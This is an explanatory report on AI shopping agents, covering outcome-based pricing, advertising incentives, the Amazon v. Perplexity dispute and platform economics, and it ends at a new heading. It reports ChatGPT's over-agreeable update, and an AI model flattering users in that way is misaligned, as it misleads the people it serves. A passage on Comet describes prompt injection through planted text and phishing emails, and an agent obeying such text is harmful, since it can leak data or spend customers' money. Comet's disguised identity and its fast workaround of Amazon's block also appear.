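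Zendesk's 72-hour wait catches customers who soon return to the same conversation, but it would miss someone who gives up and buys elsewhere. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk promises independent verification of every resolution. However, the verifier is Zendesk's own AI model, so the company is checking the resolutions it bills for. The model also has only the transcript to work from, so even an unbiased check can't establish whether a customer's shower still drips.

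A business that buys such an agent can protect itself by reading a sample of conversations, calling some of the customers who went silent, and counting how many contact it again within a month. It also has enough cases to notice a pattern and enough money at stake to cancel. According to Futurum, Zendesk's engineers also work with clients to define a successful resolution.

A shopper has none of these protections. Someone who asks an agent for a showerhead wants one that fits, arrives intact and still works next year. The agent's maker can confirm delivery within days, but it won't hear about a leak eleven months later unless the shopper complains. If the maker charged for "successful purchases", it would probably define success as an order not returned within 30 days. That would be better than charging for clicks, but it would still give the maker a reason to prefer products that are good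 enough to keep over products that last.

### OpenAI's stated aims

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It argued that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, because an agent can book an appointment while the user is elsewhere. OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

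The post gives no figure for how many people leave having done what they came for. Return visits are much easier to count, but they are ambiguous because people come back out of habit as well as because a tool is useful.

The post also describes how a measure of satisfaction can go wrong. An update earlier in 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it sometimes wrote what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. OpenAI withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and said it was working on measuring long-term usefulness. A shopping assistant could fail in the same way by praising whatever its user already wanted to buy.

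*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a December 2026 memo to staff in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main metric. This measure gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" because it takes another step to turn them into revenue. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and its revenue at the end of November was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below target.

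The memo ranks revenue above an engagement metric, but revenue doesn't measure outcomes either. Better outcomes can raise revenue, since a subscriber who gets good results has a reason to keep paying. On the free plan, though, a click on an advert earns money whether or not the person's problem is solved. Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, and a showerhead that fails after eleven months would fall outside that period.

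### Would a company funded by adverts switch?

The showerhead example gives one reason to doubt it. Suppose a marketplace earns a 15% commission, or $9, on each $60 showerhead that a customer keeps, plus 20 cents a visit from sponsored listings.

| Marketplace's daily income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | $216 (24 kept) | $288 (32 kept) |
| Sponsored listings | $200 (1,000 visits) | $10 (50 visits) |
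| Total | $416 | $298 |

The sellers sell more and the buyers return less, but the marketplace earns 28% less. It would have to raise its commission from 15% to about 21% to make up the difference. Until it does, a manager whose bonus depends on income has good reason to keep measuring success by visits.

When companies that sell adverts measure outcomes, they mostly measure their advertisers' outcomes. In ChatGPT, an advertiser can choose to aim for views, clicks or conversions (results such as a sale), while OpenAI charges for views or valid clicks. If someone with a limescale problem needs only vinegar but buys a $60 showerhead from an advert, the advertiser records a success even though the purchase was unnecessary.

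NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems, separate teams for tuning adverts and for working on the model's behaviour, and a ban on advertisers paying to influence answers. Auditors could measure outcomes, such as how often users have to ask the same question again. OpenAI could withhold adverts from a random group of free users for several months, then publish this figure for them and for the free users who saw adverts. That would test whether adverts get in the way of solving people's problems, though it could not reveal a change that OpenAI had made to everyone's answers.

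## Can a platform keep other companies' agents out?

In the United States, a platform can write rules against outside agents and put up technical blocks, but the main federal anti-hacking law probably won't help it against an agent that works through the shopper's own browser. A federal appeals court reached that view in August 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity. Amazon has since turned to contract law, while some other retailers allow agents under certain conditions.

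### What Amazon loses, and the reasons it gives

Suppose a shopper asks Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy a showerhead on Amazon. Comet's assistant opens the site in the shopper's account, compares products and places the order. Amazon still gets the sale, but the shopper doesn't see the sponsored listings or any extras Amazon might suggest, such as sealing tape. Amazon also learns less about the shopper's taste because the agent does the clicking. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising income that depends on people browsing at $68.6 billion.

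Perplexity says this is why Amazon objects. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity calls Amazon "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. Amazon gives other reasons, most fully in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025.

One reason is the quality of the orders. In the letter, Amazon warns that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, and complains that it doesn't let customers add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon also brings up Buy with Pro, an earlier Perplexity feature that in 2024 placed orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers could have had trouble returning those goods, and Perplexity agreed to stop.

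Comet uses the shopper's own account, which should remove most of the returns problem. Wrong orders are a more serious worry, since the AI models in Visa's shopping test failed 43% of their attempts. But shoppers choose the agent and can stop using it, so the risk of wrong orders is a weak reason for the shop to make that choice for them.

Security is a better reason to keep agents out. An AI that reads web pages and emails can mistake text planted by an attacker for its user's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Amazon's letter cites reports that one click could make Comet steal data, and that Comet followed a link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank details. An agent hijacked while logged in to a shop could spend the customer's money. But the attacks Amazon cites did not start on its pages, and keeping Comet off Amazon would protect only the user's Amazon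 account.

Others have also complained about how Perplexity handles data. Chen (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, that a new suit disputes whether Comet's setting for controlling access to browsing history works. No court has ruled on that claim.

Amazon's strongest complaint is that Comet hides what it is. Every browser sends websites a short line of text, the user-agent string, which names the program. Comet's string named Google Chrome, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. A shop that can't recognise an agent can't easily slow it down, warn the customer or trace a fraud. But Amazon had already told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products, so it would probably have blocked Comet if Comet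 had identified itself.

### From the first block to the September refusal

Amazon first tried a technical barrier. According to its lawsuit, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon restricted Comet's access to customers' accounts on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the barrier. Amazon's staff complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September.

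Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law. The CFAA makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information from them and caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year.

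On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, and that the customers' permission did not change this. The order was due to take effect on 17 March. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it while Perplexity appealed. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the injunction never took effect.

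Three judges heard the appeal in June, and on 4 August they threw out the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm comparatively weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling that rejected its bid to block Perplexity, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

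*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's servers contradicted. The appeals court's decision depends on how Comet works, so new evidence on that point could reopen the question of access.

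### Why the screenshots mattered

When a shopper asks Comet's assistant for a showerhead on Amazon, the work is split between two sets of computers:

1. The browser on the shopper's computer asks Amazon for a page and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's AI works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as which button to click.
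4. The browser carries out the instruction, and Amazon receives a request from the shopper's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this process. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the judges drew on to describe the technology, adds that the shopper's Amazon password stays on the shopper's device. Amazon points out in its letter that Perplexity's terms allow it to collect passwords. Both can be true, because a company's terms may allow more than its product does.

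Following an earlier Supreme Court decision, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and they read "whoever" as meaning a person, which includes a company but not software. They therefore treated the assistant as a tool that the shopper used to enter Amazon's system, while Perplexity only received pictures and sent back advice. Because they decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whether Amazon's permission was required.

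Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that combined people's social media accounts in one place. Power's users had agreed to its actions, but Facebook had sent Power a warning letter and blocked it, and the Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing. The facts look similar, but Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Comet's requests pass through the shopper's computer. In this respect, the judges found Comet closer to a browser extension that collected data already on the user's machine, which was at issue in another case involving Facebook's owner.

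They also worried about shoppers, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. A broad reading could have made criminals of people who used an AI browser against a shop's wishes. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The distinction works for Comet but may not last. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, the shopper could give the same instruction and receive the same showerhead, but Perplexity, rather than the shopper, might be accessing Amazon. The judges also left open whether more autonomous agents would be treated differently. An agent that restocks printer paper without being asked each time may have less protection than one that a shopper directs, even if it does exactly what its owner wants.

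In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does much more than display pages, and noted that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the judges did not choose between the two comparisons. Amazon's description seems more accurate, since Safari doesn't choose what to buy, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the shopper has asked the assistant to choose.

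### Should a shop be able to refuse?

In its public statement on the suit, Amazon says that applications offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It points out that food delivery apps work this way with restaurants, and online travel agencies do so with airlines.

Perplexity prefers to compare its agent to a person the customer has hired, and it accused Amazon of not believing in people's "right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive. This comparison fits a shopping agent somewhat better than the comparison to a delivery app does. A delivery app advertises a restaurant's food to the public and puts its own name on the service, while Comet acts for one customer, who already has an account. But a shop can also ask a hired shopper to leave, so the comparison doesn't give Perplexity a right to enter.

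If agents must respect a shop's refusal, as Amazon argues, then merchants should also be able to refuse orders from Amazon's own Buy for Me agent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed its brief for Perplexity with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. They argued that Congress wrote the CFAA to punish break-ins, after a series of computer intrusions and with the hacking film *WarGames* in mind. Using the law against Comet, they said, would give companies a veto over how people use the web, discourage useful tools and weaken competition. The brief also cites a 2016 investigation of Amazon's shopping algorithm by the news organisation ProPublica, a kind of scrutiny that shops might want to prevent.

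Some of the groups have their own interests in the outcome. Mozilla makes a browser, and another signatory, the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection, includes businesses that want access to public web data. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, also backed Perplexity.

The groups' argument is strongest for pages that anyone can open. EFF points out that the great majority of Amazon's pages are public, so Comet mostly receives what any visitor would. But that doesn't answer Chesney's concern about password-protected accounts, and an agent usually needs to sign in to buy something. The judges' point that the customer is the one signing in is a better answer for accounts.

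Publishers sided with Amazon. The News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief, as did Digital Content Next, whose members reach 95% of Americans online, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026). Many publishers keep articles behind a login, and they may fear that an agent could use one reader's subscription to copy them. That fear is reasonable, but copyright law and subscription terms address copying more directly than an anti-hacking law does.

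### What the ruling leaves Amazon

The appeals court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available before trial, and it limited its decision to "access" under the two hacking laws. Other claims remain open. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

The footnote leaves Amazon with an awkward choice, because if the shopper is the one accessing the site, the shopper may also be breaking its rules. Amazon could suspend or even sue customers who use Comet, but it would be punishing people who were trying to buy something. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman also warns that people could face serious legal trouble for ordinary browsing if more sites relied on such terms.

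Contract law can also work against the company that makes the tool. In 2022 the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorised access. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. To make a similar contract claim, Amazon would first have to show that its terms bind Perplexity as well as Perplexity's users. The accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024 might help Amazon show this.

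The ruling also does not oblige Amazon to serve any agent, and Amazon remains free to use technical blocks. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. If Muse signs in to Amazon from Meta's computers, the August ruling may protect Meta less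 than it protects Perplexity.

Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI already asks shops to recognise its agents by their signed requests, so it would be harder for Amazon to accuse OpenAI of disguising them. Amazon could still rely on its broader claim that a shop may refuse an agent even if it identifies itself.

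### What other retailers do

Retailers differ in how much access they give AI agents. The table draws on PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (October 2026).

| Retailer | Policy on other companies' AI |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while building its own |
| Tapestry, the owner of Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
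| Walmart | Lets shoppers pick its products in Google's Gemini, then has its own assistant, Sparky, take over the basket |
| QVC, the television shopping company | Lets agents complete purchases |

Walmart's arrangement lets it keep the part of the sale where a shop can recognise its customer and suggest extras. It also avoids the dispute over hidden agents, because Google and Walmart have agreed how the handover works. Amazon sits on the council that oversees Google's shopping protocol, but has so far kept its own shop closed to other companies' agents.

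Amazon may eventually do something similar. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Customer Experience Dive likewise interprets the lawsuit as an attempt to set the terms for outside agents' access.

Amazon can keep agents out for longer than most retailers because many shoppers will go to its site themselves if their agent can't. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of people's most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website. A smaller shop that blocks agents risks losing the sale to one that admits them.

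### Access under EU and UK law

European competition rules could limit a platform's freedom to refuse other companies' agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In September 2023 the European Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper for its marketplace and its advertising business. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give customers, and any third party they authorise, free and continuous access to the data that the customers' activity generates.

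A shopper in France could therefore authorise an agent to fetch their Amazon order history, which would help it learn their taste or predict when they will run out of printer paper. But the article covers only data, so it doesn't require Amazon to let the agent place an order.

The Act could also apply to companies that make agents. Its list of regulated services includes virtual assistants, which it defines as software that processes requests and gives access to other services. That description fits many shopping agents, so a company whose agent became popular enough in the EU could have to meet a gatekeeper's duties.

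The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on a company once it finds that the company has "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. Its first such decisions, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The CMA included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in the search decision but left out the Gemini assistant, an exclusion it said it would keep under review. These decisions give the CMA no power over which agents Amazon allows into its shop, but they could matter if a phone maker favoured its own shopping agent over a rival's.

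## Will agents weaken today's platforms or become the next ones?

Agents could do either. By December 2026 they had taken little business from the largest shopping platforms, partly because few people buy through outside agents and partly because Amazon tries to keep those agents out. But Meta and OpenAI now have a direct relationship with people who shop through their assistants, the kind of relationship that made Google and Amazon so profitable.

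There are four main views of how agents could affect today's platforms. Agents may deal directly with sellers and reduce the role of marketplaces. An assistant may replace the marketplace. Today's platforms may supply the agents themselves. Or most people may keep choosing what they buy.

### Agents lent by a shop and agents brought by the shopper

All four views depend on who supplies the agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, calls a platform's own agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Alexa for Shopping is one when it helps someone buy on Amazon. The paper calls an outside agent that the shopper brings, such as Meta's Muse or an OpenAI dot, a "bring-your-own" agent. Such an agent can carry the shopper's instructions from shop to shop.

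Amazon's agent needs no setup, and it can use the customer's past orders and Amazon's live stock figures. But it may steer the customer towards products that earn Amazon more, and Amazon has little reason to let it mention that another shop sells the same showerhead for $10 less. An outside agent can make that comparison, and it keeps what it has learned about the customer when they move between shops. But a shop can limit the outside agent's access by slowing it down, giving it worse data or blocking it.

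An outside agent has some advantages for the shop too. Its maker pays for the computing, and the shop may get less of the blame when the agent makes a mistake. But the shop learns less about the customer and has fewer chances to influence the purchase.

The phrase "bring-your-own" makes these agents sound more independent than they are. Shahidi and colleagues expect few people to build their own, so most will bring one made by a large company. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve without its user knowing. Muse doesn't work for Amazon, but it comes from a company that earns most of its money from adverts.

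### Sellers and agents without a marketplace

Shahidi and colleagues start from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the costs of using a market shape how people organise business. These transaction costs include finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its word. Much of the cost is human time, and an agent can do the same work for very little.

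Agents threaten marketplaces because marketplaces exist partly to save people the work of contacting and comparing sellers. Few people have time to write to forty showerhead makers, so Amazon puts their products on one page in a standard format and charges the makers for being there. An agent could write to all forty, ask whether each model fits a 1960s pipe, and order from the best one.

Researchers at Microsoft make the strongest case that this could happen. They regard today's shopping agents as a halfway stage, because most imitate a person clicking through a website and can ask only what the page allows. A caterer's website, for example, may offer only a contact form. The researchers expect the larger change to come when a shopper's agent can talk freely with a seller's agent.

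Their main example is changing tax preparers. People stay with one they don't much like because they would have to explain their finances again to a new one. An agent that already knows those finances could explain them to ten preparers at once. When communication takes so little effort, the Microsoft researchers argue, agents could in principle make intermediary platforms unnecessary, and power would spread to many sellers.

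But platforms also help people find sellers, vet those sellers, fix problems with orders, and spread their costs over many customers. A travel site, for example, can sell trip insurance and settle a dispute with a hotel. The researchers say platforms might therefore survive but earn less, because agents would make it easy to switch between them. They also describe an opposite outcome, in which a few companies give agents away and let them deal only with approved partners, much as app stores do today.

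Shahidi and colleagues identify congestion as another problem, because everybody can make requests when asking takes no effort. In their example, AI-written cover letters can overwhelm employers with applications and make it harder to pick the right person.

The same could happen to a plumber. Suppose 500 households in a town need one this month, and each asks three of the town's forty plumbers for a quote, so each plumber gets about 38 requests on average. If every household's agent asks all forty, each plumber gets 500 requests, though the town still has only 500 jobs. The plumbers would have to ignore most of the requests, charge for quotes, or pay someone to pick out the serious ones.

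Identifying serious customers is the kind of work platforms do, so easier communication can create new jobs for intermediaries while removing old ones. Some companies are already taking on these new jobs. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each page they read. Shopify is setting itself up as the intermediary between AI companies and merchants, according to AI Central's *The New Middlemen*.

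The history of the web also counts against the idea that intermediaries will fade. In the late 1990s online commerce was becoming more decentralised, and few people foresaw how much a handful of platforms would dominate it. According to aggregation theory, the trend reversed because people needed help choosing.

### The assistant as the new aggregator

Thompson, who developed aggregation theory, thinks the same thing will happen again with a different company in the middle. In September 2026 he wrote that "Agents are the ultimate Aggregators" and that providing them is "tech's biggest prize". People open an app because they want a showerhead, a hotel room or a taxi, and if an agent can get all three, they have less reason to open those apps.

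A company that aggregates suppliers can become a supplier to a larger aggregator. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Thompson gives the example of Booking.com, which makes hotels compete for its users but is also one of Google's biggest customers, because many travellers start with a search. If shoppers start with Muse or ChatGPT, Amazon could end up in the same position. Its purchases of ChatGPT adverts may be an early sign of this.

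The companies that could take over the role have different plans. In the same interview, from January 2026, Thompson said that OpenAI wants to be the place where people do everything, while Google wants to equip every shop to sell through agents because it expects shoppers to start with Google anyway. He thought a sceptic would compare OpenAI to AOL, which tried in the 1990s to keep its users inside its own internet service and lost out to the open web. Under either plan, the company that receives the shopper's request gains power over the sellers.

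Sellers could suffer in such a market, because if an agent compares everything that can be put in a table, products with similar specifications have to compete on price alone. Thompson compares this to what the internet did to newspapers. Thompson also worries about qualities that nobody measures, such as how pleasant a product is to use. Collison replied that a power adapter doesn't need a soul, and Thompson partly agreed, since cheap, anonymous goods have let many people buy things they couldn't afford before.

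An assistant may not hold its users as strongly as Google does. In Stratechery's *Commoditizing Suppliers*, Thompson argues that OpenAI needs an advertising model to beat Google as an aggregator, and OpenAI's adverts still earn about 1% of what Google's do. Meta has a large advertising business, but its agent, Muse, is new. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October 2026. That is fast growth for an app released in September, but most American shoppers have never used it.

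### Platforms that supply their own agents

Mobile Dev Memo's *Agentic commerce is a mirage* (2025) accepts that shopping by agent is inevitable but argues that independent agents won't be the ones to profit. If people come to like it, Amazon can offer it to them, and Amazon already has the stock, warehouses, payment details and years of purchase records. To win, a rival would therefore have to build "a better Amazon", not just a better search tool.

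According to the article, platforms also guard their data closely because they use it for more than completing a sale. Amazon uses its record of what each customer buys to target adverts, recommend products and set prices, so the record of a sale may be worth as much to it as the sale. Shopify, which had little advertising to protect, let agents browse its merchants' products. It kept control of the part of the sale that mattered most to it by requiring a person to review each purchase and Shopify's own service to take the payment.

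Amazon has done much of what the argument predicts. More than 300 million customers used its assistant in 2025, according to Ivinco's *Amazon's Walled Garden Strategy for AI Shopping* (2026). Its Buy for Me feature lets shoppers buy products that Amazon doesn't stock. Forrester reports that Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026, so Amazon stands to gain even if shoppers move to ChatGPT.

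The argument works better for some platforms than for others. Amazon and Walmart own warehouses full of goods, but a hotel-booking site owns no rooms and eBay holds few of the products that people sell on it. An agent that could reach the hotels or sellers directly would need the booking site or eBay less. This may be why eBay changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents", a change reported in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026).

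A platform's own agent also can't give impartial advice about whether to shop elsewhere while its owner depends on the sale, and better technology won't change that. Many people won't mind this when buying printer paper, but they may when buying a $900 washing machine.

### People who go on choosing

Those who doubt that agents will take over most shopping say that shopping isn't only a chore. Plenty of people like looking at clothes, and choosing a present is part of giving it. Shahidi and colleagues write that people use agents only for the result, and that nobody enjoys watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills. That is true of gas grills, but less so of clothes and presents.

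Even people who dislike shopping may find some purchases hard to hand over. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to delegate least where their preferences have many parts, because an agent's small misunderstandings add up. In their example, someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, which are easy to explain to an agent, while someone buying a house may care about dozens of things, including the light, the neighbours and the journey to work.

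Some of the people who make this case have an interest in agents succeeding. Collison, whose company sells payment tools for agents, described the idea of asking an agent to book a whole honeymoon in Japan and said "no one actually does things that way". Thompson has strong opinions about paper towels but would be happy for software to reorder them once the brand was settled. Herrera cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will handle 10% to 20% of American online spending by 2030, or $190 billion to $385 billion. Even at the top of that range, people would do 80% of the spending themselves.

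Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that few customers buy this way because outside agents are "still not great" and no easier to use than a shop's own site. He may be right about the numbers, but outside agents are inconvenient for Amazon's customers partly because Amazon blocks them. Mark Zuckerberg, who has the opposite interest, says shopping is the most common use of Muse.

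Platforms could also lose some power under this view. If people ask an assistant questions and then buy from a shop themselves, the assistant decides which shops they hear about. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* points out that this makes the assistant a source of referrals, as search engines have always been. Google became one of the world's most profitable companies by charging for referrals.

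### Where the money from a $100 sale goes

When an outside merchant sells a $100 showerhead on Amazon, Amazon usually takes a 15% commission, or $15. That rate appears in Marginal Revolution's *I was curious, so I asked* (2025). The blog post seems to reproduce a chatbot's answer, but the rate matches what Amazon charges in many product categories.

The merchant's advertising cost is estimated here from a rough average. Herrera puts Amazon's yearly advertising revenue at $68.6 billion, and Ivinco puts the value of everything sold on Amazon at $830 billion. That is about $8 of adverts for every $100 of sales. This merchant's figure could be much higher or lower, because the average includes products that Amazon sells itself, some of the adverts appear outside the shop, and sellers in crowded categories spend more.

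So Amazon keeps about $23 today. The merchant gets $77, which has to cover making, storing and delivering the showerhead. The first row of the table uses actual rates and averages, while the other splits are illustrations.

| How the sale happens | Marketplace | Assistant's maker | Payment and dispute services | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, on Amazon | $23 | $0 | included in commission | $77 |
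| The agent orders from the seller directly | $0 | $0 | $6 | $94 |
| A new assistant brings the customer | $0 | $4 | $3 | $93 |
| A dominant assistant brings the customer | $0 | $20 | $3 | $77 |
| Amazon's own agent makes the sale | $23 | $0 | included in commission | $77 |
| A person asks an assistant, then buys on Amazon | $22 | $1 | included in commission | $77 |

If the agent orders directly, the seller might pay $3 to a payment company and $3 to a service that vets sellers and settles disputes. The seller would then be $17 better off than today, though it would probably lose some of that gain. Sending single parcels could cost it more than using a large delivery network, and if every rival saves the same $17, competition will force sellers to pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices.

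The $4 for a new assistant is based on the 4% fee that OpenAI charged Shopify merchants when customers paid inside ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. OpenAI has since withdrawn that checkout. A new assistant has to keep its fees low because sellers can manage without it. If most shoppers came to rely on the assistant, its maker could charge a 12% commission plus $8 for a good position. The seller would then pay $20 to the assistant's maker and $3 to the payment company, the same $23 it had paid Amazon.

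With its own agent, Amazon could keep its $23 by charging sellers to be recommended instead of to be seen. The $1 in the last row is Amazon's average spending per sale on an assistant's adverts, though most sales would cost it nothing and a few would cost it a lot.

### Switching between assistants

An assistant's ability to charge like a dominant marketplace depends on how hard it is for users to leave. An assistant that has learned someone's pipe size, shoe size and dislike of stiff shoes is more useful than a new one that has to ask. Stocker and Lehr expect this memory to lock customers in, although agents could also make switching between shopping platforms easier.

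Suppose someone would need an hour to give a new assistant the information their old one had, values that hour at $20, and spends $2,000 a year through the assistant. Purchases through the old assistant could cost up to 1% more for a year before switching would save them money. That is a small barrier to switching, but it grows if the old assistant also holds the person's saved cards, shop accounts, unfinished returns and years of orders, which can't easily be transferred in a written summary.

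Most people probably aren't locked in to one assistant yet. Iannelli and Ai's panel included people who used both ChatGPT and Gemini, and nobody has to close one account to open another. Rules that let people move their data would help keep it that way, as would assistants that can import memories from a rival.

### Delivery and returns

An agent can find a showerhead in seconds, but someone still has to deliver it and take it back if it leaks. Thompson calls Amazon's investments in the physical world "an AI moat", a lasting defence against AI companies, and thinks they create room for a deal between Amazon and Meta.

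Platforms are best defended in goods that people need quickly, buy often or return a lot. Someone who runs out of nappies wants them tomorrow, which takes a warehouse nearby. A showerhead buyer can wait four days for an ordinary parcel service, so the maker can compete from anywhere. Software needs no delivery, and a coding agent can sign up for a database without a marketplace. If agents weaken intermediaries, they will probably do so first for services and for goods people don't need quickly.

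### Access to the shops

Amazon and Meta have met several times to discuss letting Muse back in, according to Herrera. The two main issues are how they would handle adverts and search results. Amazon's executives worry about losing advertising income, about the quality of what Muse would show people, and about a weaker relationship with customers. Both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal.

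The $100 sale helps to explain why adverts matter so much in these talks. Suppose 100 of Muse's users each want to buy such a showerhead on Amazon. If Amazon lets Muse in and Muse ignores the adverts, Amazon earns only its commission, $1,500 in total. If Amazon blocks Muse, some users will come to the site themselves, see the adverts and bring in $23 each, while others will buy elsewhere. Amazon earns more by blocking Muse if at least 66 of the 100 still buy on its site.

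That would change if Meta paid Amazon $4 for each sale. Amazon would then earn $1,900 by letting Muse in, and blocking would pay only if at least 83 of the 100 came back. Jassy said in November that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", which might mean a payment of this kind. These sums use revenue instead of profit. Using profit would make blocking look better, because adverts are probably more profitable than commission. The sums also leave out customers who get used to another shop and never return, and including them would make blocking look worse.

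A small shop with no advertising income to protect has a much easier choice, because it loses a sale with every customer it turns away. So agents will probably gain access to small shops first, and the more shops they can reach, the fewer shoppers will return to Amazon themselves. Thompson similarly concludes that Walmart's cooperation would let Meta wait until Amazon gives in.

Courts and regulators also affect which agents can operate on platforms. The August ruling on Perplexity's browser weakened one of Amazon's legal tools against agents, although Amazon can still block them by technical means. In a similar dispute in Europe, Rinehart reports, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's rules restricting other companies' AI chatbots on WhatsApp.

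### Who sets the default

Most people will use whichever agent is already there. More than 300 million people used Amazon's assistant in a year, and they found it inside an app they already had. People had to install Muse, and about 10 million set it up in its first weeks. These figures cover different countries and lengths of time, so they don't measure which agent people prefer.

The default agent could also come from a phone or a browser. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents, which cost almost nothing to copy, may end up free, funded by adverts or by sales of phones and delivery services. That would favour Apple and Google, which control the software on most phones. An assistant's maker might also pay to be a phone's default, as Google has done with its search engine on Apple's devices.

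Phone defaults would help agents from outside the shopping platforms, while defaults in a shop's app help the platform's own agent. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, quotes Shahidi as saying that either kind of agent could win, and that the decisions companies and regulators are making now will "be hard to reverse once defaults are set". To keep the choice open, a regulator could require phone makers to ask new owners which assistant they want, and shops to treat that assistant no worse than their own.

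## What do economic models predict for prices, sellers and shoppers?

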